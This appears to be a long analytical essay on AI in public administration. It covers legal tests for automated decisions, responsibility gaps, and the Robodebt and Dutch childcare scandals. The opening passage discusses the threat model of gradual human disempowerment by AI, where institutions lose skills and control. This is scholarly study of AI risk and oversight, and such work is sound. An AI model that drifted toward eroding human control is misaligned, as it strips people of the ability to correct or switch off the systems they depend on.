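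Suppose a ministry has 40 experienced law drafters, of whom 15 per cent leave each year. If it stops hiring, it will have about 18 after five years and 8 after ten. Those who remain will also be out of practice if they have mostly been approving AI drafts. The minister can still switch off the system at any time, but if a new drafter needs three years of training, the ministry won't be back to normal until long after the next election. These numbers are invented, and Kulveit and colleagues write about the labour market in general. They make an argument about incentives and do not measure skill loss in ministries.

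Kulveit and colleagues make the larger claim that this could happen across whole societies. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that reason weakens. Losing human influence in one area also weakens it in others, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to shape policy. The researchers think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

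Critics doubt that it would happen so quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. Yet resistance depends on people noticing a loss, and the record may not show one. Jedlička also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms, and a ministry without drafters is a fairly clear case of it.

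The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to look at two familiar risks, AI systems with the wrong goals and power in too few human hands, rather than as an important separate risk. If AI systems do what their operators want, somebody still has control. In the law drafters' ministry, that somebody might be a contractor or a small technical team.

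This matters for accountability, because a parliament can question a technical team. It is less comforting for the minister, who has lost control either way. A possible reply is that the minister can lose control without anyone else gaining it, because a ministry's system may follow targets and procedures that have built up over years and don't match what any living person wants.

### Telling the two roles apart

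Official descriptions don't reliably show whether AI has a preparatory or a central role, because "adviser" and "decision support" can describe both. An inspector would learn more by looking at how the work gets done.

| What to examine | Preparatory role | Central role |
|---|---|---|
| What the person signs | A decision on one case, or a choice among options that officials devised | A rule, budget or plan that the system drafted |
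| What she can compare it with | A rule that people wrote | Another draft, if anyone made one |
| Who acts on it | Usually one office | Several institutions, which coordinate through it |
| Who sets targets and weights | Officials who can explain them | The system proposes or adjusts them |
| Who judges the results | People with their own data | Mostly the same system |
| What happens without it | Existing staff do the work more slowly | Staff have to rebuild the plan, perhaps without recent practice |

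For the first row, the inspector could take the last ten policy decisions a minister signed and find where each winning option first appeared in writing. Options that first appeared in an official's note or a party manifesto came from people, but if eight of the ten first appeared in an AI draft, the system is supplying most of the policies. The count would miss ideas that came up in conversation, so the inspector should also ask the officials. To test the last row, the ministry could prepare one small decision a year without the system and record how long it takes.

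The swap test, not these criteria, measures how closely people follow the system. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed whatever PXDX flagged, but PXDX's role was still preparatory because it handled one company's claims under a list that people had written. Conversely, a central system could have more than a preparatory role even if three ministers rewrote half of every plan it drafted.

When the rows conflict, the number of institutions that act on the output deserves particular attention, because it can change even if the software doesn't. When one ministry uses a ranking of flooded streets to order its files, the ranking helps prepare decisions. If two other ministries start using the same ranking to decide where to send engineers and where to offer business loans, it becomes a shared recovery plan that probably no minister has signed.

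## What the law counts as a human decision

When the relief ministry refuses a family, what the family can demand may depend on whether a court thinks a person or a program made the refusal. European data protection law has special rules for decisions that software makes alone. In similar cases, British and Australian judges apply older doctrines about who may use a public power, what they must find out first, and what must happen before a decision exists. An official's signature can be enough for one of these tests but not for another.

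### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision behind the Uber rulings, applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even with a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

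In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for a ministry to get around the word "solely" by having an official sign every decision. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

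The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges declined to treat the score as merely preparatory, because that would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency knew how the score worked but wouldn't have had to explain it to her, since it hadn't made the decision, and the bank that had made the decision generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

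The ruling depends heavily on that finding about banks. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) described it as less clear that a score is a decision, and noted that the CJEU took its description of lending from the German court. The CJEU might have ruled differently if a bank had weighed the score against income and still lent to a third of the low scorers, but it gave no percentage as a cutoff.

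If AI has the preparatory role in the flood scheme, a court would need to know how often officials follow its recommendations to refuse. Suppose the system recommends 8,000 payments and 2,000 refusals, and officials overturn 400 of the refusals and none of the payments. They follow 80 per cent of the recommended refusals, which is probably too few for "almost all cases", even though they override only 4 per cent of all recommendations, which sounds like rubber-stamping. If they overturned only 20 refusals, they would follow 99 per cent, and a family could plausibly argue that the recommendation was the decision.

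The ministry could reasonably reply that a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that nobody decided. It could also reasonably reply that SCHUFA involved three parties, whereas a ministry that runs its own system can explain both the recommendation and the refusal. It is uncertain how far courts will apply the ruling inside a single organisation. Article 22 also protects only natural persons, so a flooded shop that trades as a company can't use it.

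In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a person who faces an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to her data. If the organisation claims that this information is a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh its interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

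Article 22 may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package that the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft circulating among the member states had dropped that change by March 2026. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that three-way talks on the final text come next. The original Article 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

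### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten this part of it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy). Organisations can now let software make significant decisions about people in many more situations, but they must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The law firm Wiggin notes that strict limits remain for especially sensitive data, such as health records.

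As Huq points out, these safeguards don't cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A family refused by software alone therefore gets four safeguards, while a family refused by an official after three minutes with an AI summary may get none, though it still has whatever appeal the relief act provides. The rule also gives the ministry a reason to describe its officials' involvement as meaningful whenever it can.

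Much then depends on the word "meaningful", which the legislation leaves fairly open. Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance on the new articles. Chambers, a legal directory, advises employers that involvement must be active and genuine, and that the person must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence it before it takes effect.

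That comes close to actual control, though it puts less weight on understanding. An official with the file, twenty minutes and the power to pay would pass. Cigna's doctors had the authority to change the outcome, but at 1.2 seconds a claim, their review would surely not count as "active". A harder case is an official who has full authority to reject recommendations but only has time to write up a few rejections a day. She could pass or fail, depending on whether a regulator looked at her job description or at her working day.

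In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Article 22D lets a government minister settle some of these differences by making regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Parliament has to approve the regulations, but the government that proposes them also runs many of the systems they would cover.

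In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the existing law "patchy and confused" and recommends a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It notes that people often don't know that AI is affecting them. This is a particular problem for a test about human involvement, because a family that receives a letter with an official's name on it has no obvious reason to ask how the official reached her view.

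### Signing for the minister

Administrative law applies to the official's refusal whether or not anyone calls it automated. Under the Carltona principle, her decision counts as the minister's if she is of suitable rank, and the principle sets no minimum time for her to spend on the file. Refusals made with software's help therefore qualify easily. If the software sent out refusals by itself, no official would have acted for the minister, and the ministry would probably need legislation allowing this. Australia's business names act, for example, treats certain computer decisions as decisions of the agency.

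English judges have sometimes examined whether the official who signed a decision actually made it. In 1970 the High Court quashed the housing minister's refusal to let a company called Lavender dig gravel on farmland. He had signed the refusal himself, but under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge held that the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

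If the relief ministry instructed officials to accept every AI recommendation, a family's lawyers could make the same argument, with the software in the agriculture minister's place. Without a written instruction, the argument would be much harder to prove, because a court can't infer that officials gave up their own judgement merely from their agreement with the AI.

### The duty to inquire

A more promising argument is that the official, or her ministry, didn't find out enough before signing. The leading case concerned schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, and the education secretary had approved the plan. After an election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. The teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary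 thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

He lost in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in 1976. Huq sets out the two questions that Lord Diplock asked.

1. *Did the minister ask himself the right question?* It was not whether the selection procedure would be satisfactory, but whether the difficulties were so great that it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead.
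2. *Did he take reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it?* He knew about the teachers' threat. He had not found out whether the council could select pupils tolerably well without them.

Both questions apply to the flood scheme. The relief act might require an official to decide whether water rose above floor level in an uninsured home. If she asks instead whether the system has marked the claim as doubtful, she has answered the wrong question, even if the mark is usually right. If she asks the right question but relies on a summary that left out the surveyor's measurement, the dispute is about whether she or the ministry should have looked further.

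In a later case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that public authorities decide for themselves what to look into and how far. Even where further inquiries would have been sensible, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. This is the ordinary English standard of irrationality, named after the *Wednesbury* case. The missing information has to be so central that the decision is irrational without it. In *Balajigari*, an immigration case from 2019, the Court of Appeal added that the wider the discretion, the more the relevant information matters.

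Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority has to inquire into the system as well as the case. The authority should know whether the system suits the task and how reliable the system is, and it should know more when it relies more heavily on the output. Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, also thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly. But he doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough, and suggests that courts might review decisions more closely where AI endangers fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that judges don't need a new standard, because a system's reliability can be so central to a decision that ignoring it is irrational under *Wednesbury*.

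The disagreement matters most when a ministry has done some testing, but not much. If the relief ministry had never tested its system, it would probably lose on both Huq's view and Craig's. Suppose instead that it tested the system once, two years ago, on a smaller flood, and found 5 per cent of the recommendations wrong. A reasonable ministry could perhaps have been satisfied with that, so it would probably win under *Wednesbury*. Under a stricter standard, a judge could ask why nobody had repeated the test on the current forms, and whether most of the errors were wrongful refusals.

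A case about a different duty gives Huq some support. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its trial of live facial recognition, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The judges relied on equality legislation, which has its own rules, so the ruling doesn't settle what Tameside requires. But it shows that English judges can ask what a public body knew about its software without a specialised AI law.

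If Huq is right, claimants could use published error rates to challenge an authority's reliance on AI. The Home Office knows from its own specialists' checks that some AI summaries of asylum interviews are inaccurate or incomplete. A claimant would argue that no reasonable authority could know this and still let caseworkers rely on unchecked summaries. The Home Office would answer that caseworkers read the whole record anyway, and the outcome would depend on evidence of whether they do. An authority that never measured its error rate would rightly be in a worse position under Huq's argument, though under a looser reading of Tameside it might be better off for not having measured it.

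### A letter that nobody had decided to send

All these tests assume that somebody made a decision. An Australian case shows that this can be disputed when a computer generates the letter.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,788, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The officer on the case spoke to both men, then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, which the officer didn't read before it went out, said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115 "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

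In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the tax office's letter naturally read as saying that a lump sum would settle Pintarich's whole debt, including interest. But two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel it, so they found that no decision had been made despite the letter.

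Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the requirement of a mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already let automated systems make decisions in bulk. He would have looked at whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown a letter by saying they had meant something else. The majority replied that such mix-ups would be rare. Kerr was sceptical, given how closely people and software now work together.

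The majority's view has survived so far. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). Academic lawyers have been less satisfied with it. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, thinks the case raises the question of whether traditional doctrine is still fit for purpose, and *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

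In *Pintarich*, the mental-process test protected the tax office from its own software, though a test that requires human thought might seem to protect citizens. Suppose an official approves a batch of 100 letters without opening them, and one promises a flooded family 8,000 when she meant to ask for more documents. On the majority's reasoning, the ministry could say that nobody had decided to pay. If the letter were a refusal, the test could help the family, which might argue that its application was still undecided and ask a court to make the ministry consider it. But someone would have to prove that the official hadn't thought about the application.

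SCHUFA and *Pintarich* therefore give nearly opposite answers about what counts as a decision. The European judges counted a calculation as a decision although no person had thought about OQ, while the Australian judges did not count a formal letter issued on a public authority's behalf, because the necessary thought was missing. The courts had different purposes, since the European judges wanted to close a gap in protection and the Australian ones had to determine whether an official had used up a legal power. Still, a government that drafts thousands of letters with AI will want to know which of them bind it.

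### Duties to provide oversight

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the conditions in which people review high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires the company that supplies a system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes enabling them to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires a ministry that deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The ministry must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The UAE's decree-law requires the same when AI's part was substantial.

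The duty to inform people also covers assisted decisions, which closes one gap in the British articles. In the flood scheme, a family would learn about the system even though an official had signed the decision. High-risk uses include assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, which would probably cover the relief payments. The act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome, unless they profile people. Software that translates or indexes the files might be exempt, but software that recommends refusals should not be.

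None of this binds the relief ministry yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date covers systems for access to essential services and describes a grace period for some systems already on the market. A ministry that buys its flood system in 2026 may therefore use it for quite a while before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

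In the United States, the main rules on federal agencies' use of AI come from the White House budget office. Its memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 calls AI "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt an agency. The memorandum gave agencies a year to meet minimum standards for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight, and a way for people to appeal. An agency whose system falls short must stop using it or obtain a waiver.

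"Principal basis" resembles the CJEU's "draws strongly". If a federal agency ran the flood scheme, recommendations that officials nearly always followed would meet both descriptions. The American rule is simpler in effect because the agency must provide the safeguards whether or not an official signs the decision. But the rule is an internal executive branch instruction that another memorandum can replace.

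### When AI drafts the rule

When AI has the central role, a minister signs an eligibility rule that the system drafted. Most of the tests barely apply to the rule, because it isn't a decision about any particular family.

| Test | Does it cover the AI-drafted eligibility rule? | Indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 (EU) | No, because the rule doesn't single out a person | A refused family can challenge an automated step in its own case |
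| Articles 22A–22D (UK) | No, for the same reason | The same, if no official was meaningfully involved |
| Carltona | Satisfied, because the minister signs | A claim that she surrendered her judgement, as in the gravel case |
| Tameside | Yes, because she is using a statutory power | None needed |
| *Pintarich* (Australia) | Satisfied if she reached a conclusion, however little she examined | A dispute about a clause that she never meant to adopt |
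| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Probably not, because drafting policy isn't on the list of high-risk uses | The duties cover the system's recommendations on families |
| US memorandum | Arguably, if the draft is a principal basis for a rule that decides who gets help | The same system's recommendations on families |

The indirect routes are weaker than they look. For one of the 1,200 families that the amended rule excludes because they have no photograph, a human official read the file, saw that the photograph was missing, and refused. She was meaningfully involved, had the right rank, and made up her mind. The AI Act's oversight duties would have helped her notice a misread document but not a bad rule. A lawyer might argue that SCHUFA applies because the minister drew strongly on the AI's draft, but that would be a long stretch, because Article 22 concerns the automated evaluation of a person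 and the draft did not evaluate anyone.

*Tameside* fits better, partly because the education secretary in that case was deciding the future of a whole area's schools. The relief minister likewise has to ask the right question, which under the relief act is presumably which flooded households need help. Optimising the share of approved households paid within 30 days does not answer that question. She also has to inform herself, and the number of entitled families the rule would exclude is among the most relevant facts. Because her discretion is wide, *Balajigari* also favours the families.

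They might still lose. Judges are reluctant to second-guess how a minister spends a limited budget, and this minister could argue that photographs reduce fraud and that a reasonable minister would have been satisfied with an accurate forecast of spending. If they won, the court would quash the rule, but she would ask for the missing figure and could then sign the same rule again. This time she would have signed it knowing about the 1,200 families, and a parliamentary committee could ask her why she left them out.

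The duty is hardest to apply to the plan that three ministries share. Unless the relief act or the cabinet makes someone responsible for dividing the money among homes, farms and shops, all three ministers can meet their duty by informing themselves about the parts they sign, even if none of them has examined how the money is divided.

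## Who answers when a decision goes wrong

Even if a court found that none of the three flood ministers had broken the law, the 1,200 families who got no help because of the photograph rule would still want an explanation, and probably money. They might also want to know whose fault it was.

The official whose name is on the refusals is the easiest person to blame. Blaming her would be fair only if she could have prevented or corrected them, and useful only if it made the next mistake less likely.

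### No blame without control

In philosophy, the control condition is the idea that people aren't to blame for what they can't control. In Matthias's (2004) version, from *The responsibility gap*, a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts, can freely decide to act, and can choose from a suitable set of alternatives.

For ordinary machines, it is usually clear who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an owner who follows it controls the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

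Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and his company loses a lot of money. The lift's owner didn't choose this behaviour and its manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, so it would be unjust to blame either. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

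In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. This matters for governments because a ministry that couldn't have predicted a particular error may still have been careless in buying the system.

Some philosophers don't think the gap is a serious problem. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this if the risk was as low as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that lawyers are still arguing about whether AI can have standards of reasonable care like those for bridges.

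### Many hands and four gaps

Large organisations had similar trouble long before machine learning. Political theorists call it the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In the flood scheme, an analyst proposed the 30-day target and the ministers adopted it. The system drafted the photograph rule, a contractor maintained the system, and officials applied the rule. Each of these people can blame someone else with some justification.

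Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes this problem worse because agencies exchange more data and discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. They also think the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems.

| Gap | What is missing | In the flood scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it would be fair to blame | Everyone involved in the photograph rule has a reasonable excuse |
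| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The official can't tell a family why the system recommended refusal |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to a forum | The ministry can't tell parliament how the scoring works, because the contractor won't disclose it |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who are able and willing to do it | The contractor's engineers think only about speed |

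Closing one gap can leave the others open. If parliament made the contractor pay for every wrongful refusal, the families would get their money, but the official still couldn't explain the refusals. A better explanation of each score would help the official but wouldn't lead anyone to ask which families the rule leaves out.

### Blaming the nearest person

People can also put too much blame on one person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when an automated system fails, people blame a human operator who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

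One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the core, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper's front page blamed it primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that the headlines left out the people who had designed the control room and put off the repairs.

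A caseworker with five minutes per file and a summary that hides an omission is in a similar position, and her signature makes her even easier to find. Punishing her may also achieve little. If she can catch only 30 per cent of the system's errors in five minutes, fear of dismissal won't give her more time to read, but a manager who had to answer for the same errors might give her ten minutes.

### What comes with the office

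A minister can't use the control condition as an excuse so easily. When she takes office, she accepts responsibility for the arrangements she runs. She may have no control over a particular refusal, but she can decide whether to buy the system, how many officials to employ, and when to stop using it. This argument still requires control, but over the arrangement rather than the single case.

The Australian Public Service Commission took a similar view of senior officials after the Robodebt scandal. Leaders who delegate work remain accountable for it. They don't have to know everything, but they have to give their staff enough time, skill and information, and "but I wasn't told" is not an adequate excuse.

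If a minister asks sensible questions and her officials lie to her, she may not be to blame for what follows. She still has to explain the failure to parliament, because that duty comes with the office. The state can also owe compensation when nobody was at fault. We can therefore be strict about explanations and compensation while being careful about blame.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services took each person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt against them.

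Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and then lost her job. She correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights.

Anyone could have found this error with a calculator. The program followed its designers' instructions, so there was no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes.

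Once the online version was running, no official had to sign each debt. But Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had approved the proposal for the scheme in early 2015, and the Cabinet had adopted it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Cabinet approved the scheme on the basis of a misleading description. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), Mark Withnell, a senior official in the Department of Human Services, knew that automatic averaging would be central to the scheme. Yet he told officials in the Department of Social Services, who were helping to prepare the Cabinet submission, that the scheme would not involve averaging. The commission was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee itself.

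Investigators differed in how much they expected of the minister. A royal commission found in 2023 that Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why his department had apparently dropped its view that the scheme needed new legislation. It also accepted that the department should have warned him about possible legal problems, The New Daily (2023) reported. Morrison rejected all the findings against him. The anti-corruption commission, which had to decide only whether anyone had acted corruptly, did not find that he had. According to the Kyabram Free Press, it attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The royal commission's standard is close to the duty to inquire, and it seems more useful for AI, because a minister who reads a confidently worded draft will often have no warning of a problem except an unexplained change.

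About 526,000 people received debt notices. *Accountability and justice*, which called for the royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million.

Few officials faced a penalty. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports on inquiries into 16 current and former public servants. Reviewers found that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Only four of the 12 still worked for the public service. Their penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions, though one of them retired before the penalty could apply. The other eight, including two former heads of the Department of Human Services, had already left, so the main consequence for them is having to disclose the finding,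 if asked, when they seek public service work in the next five years.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions they had made during the investigation. Barring the use of such admissions in court helps public accountability by making it easier to get the truth from witnesses, but here it made criminal liability, the most serious form of blame, harder to enforce.

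The state paid far more than any individual did. A court approved a Robodebt settlement of A$1.8 billion in 2021, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The scandal has cost the government, and ultimately taxpayers, more than A$2.4 billion.

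Robodebt doesn't fit Elish's account very well. The inquiries mostly blamed senior people, and the Australian Public Service Commission acknowledged that front-line staff had raised concerns and been ignored. One reason may be that those staff hadn't signed the debts. If an AI system had drafted each debt notice for a caseworker to approve, thousands of signatures could have been used as grounds for blaming caseworkers.

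### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people signed individual decisions on childcare benefit. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for officials to check. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. The official who checked a high-scoring application wasn't told what had raised the score.

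The model therefore had a preparatory role, and officials decided whether to stop payments or demand the money back. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who couldn't document a few hundred euros of her own contribution might have to repay a whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials also opened fraud investigations into all the clients of certain childcare agencies, which they could do without the model. The model therefore explains why some parents came under suspicion, but not why the penalties were so severe.

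In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had written the law, and the administrative courts that had upheld the harsh reading of it until 2019. This is a clear case of the problem of many hands, since responsibility was spread across several bodies, including those that should have corrected the mistake.

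The whole Dutch government resigned in January 2021. This was a serious consequence, but it fell on ministers who had nothing to do with childcare benefits and not on any judges or tax officials. An election was due two months later anyway, and Mark Rutte, the prime minister, went on to lead the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, which moved money from one part of the state to another.

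The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, so the minimum payments alone come to over €1.2 billion.

Both countries used much simpler technology than today's language models. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and the Dutch model produced a risk score from a fixed list of indicators. Simple software doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer promptly for its errors. More complex software could add another difficulty, because a minister might honestly say that nobody could have predicted a particular output, which wasn't true of Robodebt's calculation.

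### Official, manager or supplier

When AI prepares decisions on individual cases, investigators can often work out who should answer for a mistake. One such mistake would be a relief ministry refusing aid to a flooded family because an AI summary left out the surveyor's measurement.

| What investigators find | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The official had the full file, enough time and good training, but didn't look | The official |
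| The manager demanded 100 files a day, knowing that nobody could check them at that speed | The manager |
| The supplier knew that the system missed handwritten measurements and told nobody | The supplier |
| The ministry knew the error rate and decided to accept it | Whoever approved the system's use |
| Nobody knew, despite competent testing | Nobody is to blame, but the ministry still has to correct the decision and compensate the family |

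Several of these findings can be true at once, and blame doesn't have to add up to 100 per cent. If the manager set an impossible pace and the supplier hid a defect, the supplier's fault doesn't halve the manager's blame. But compensation should add up to the loss, so if the family lost 8,000, the ministry and the supplier should pay 8,000 between them.

The official's share of the responsibility depends on how much time she had and on what she knew. If the ministry never told her the system's error rate, most of the responsibility for her misplaced trust belongs to the people who had that figure.

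### When the investigators rely on the same system

All of this assumes that investigators can find out what happened. In the flood example they can, because the measurement is still in the file. When AI has the central role, the forum meant to judge the decision may get its facts from the same system that prepared the decision.

Robodebt shows how much damage a dependent forum can do even without AI. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, looked into the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson left legal advice from 2014 out of her department's first reply to the Ombudsman. The second reply gave the misleading impression that the use of averaging had since changed, so the scheme no longer needed legislation. Averaging continued for another two and a half years.

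Investigators eventually found this out from other evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission used thousands of documents and heard from more than 40 witnesses, who could contradict one another and the written record.

Suppose a parliamentary committee asks why the flood scheme missed so many families, and the three ministries have the system draft their answer. The system uses the insurance register that wrongly lists 800 households as covered, and reports that almost everyone entitled to relief was paid. Nobody has lied or removed a document. The committee could question the ministers at length without finding a contradiction, because they all rely on the same wrong figure.

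A shared system could also make concealment harder. If the Ombudsman could have searched the departments' records directly, leaving one document out of a letter wouldn't have kept it hidden.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) note that agencies increasingly use AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy, while administrative law's standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume human officials. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that the systems are persons. This may help lawyers notice where power has moved, but it could also give a minister a new excuse, since she could blame an "actor" that nobody can punish.

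### What suppliers can pass on

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy AI. These organisations often have less power and money, and they are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it.

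A contract can shift liability from the supplier to the public by capping what the supplier has to pay. Suppose the relief ministry pays its contractor 2 million a year, and the contract limits the contractor's liability to one year's fee. A defect in the software then leads officials to refuse 1,200 families who should have received 8,000 each, a total loss of 9.6 million. Even if the ministry proves that the contractor was negligent, it recovers 2 million at most, and the public pays the other 7.6 million. The contractor also has little financial reason to spend more than 2 million on preventing such a defect, apart from its reputation and the hope of another contract.

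If the cap were removed, the supplier would have to buy insurance or charge more, and a small firm might not bid at all. A higher cap for defects that the supplier concealed would be a reasonable compromise, since an honest supplier could avoid that risk.

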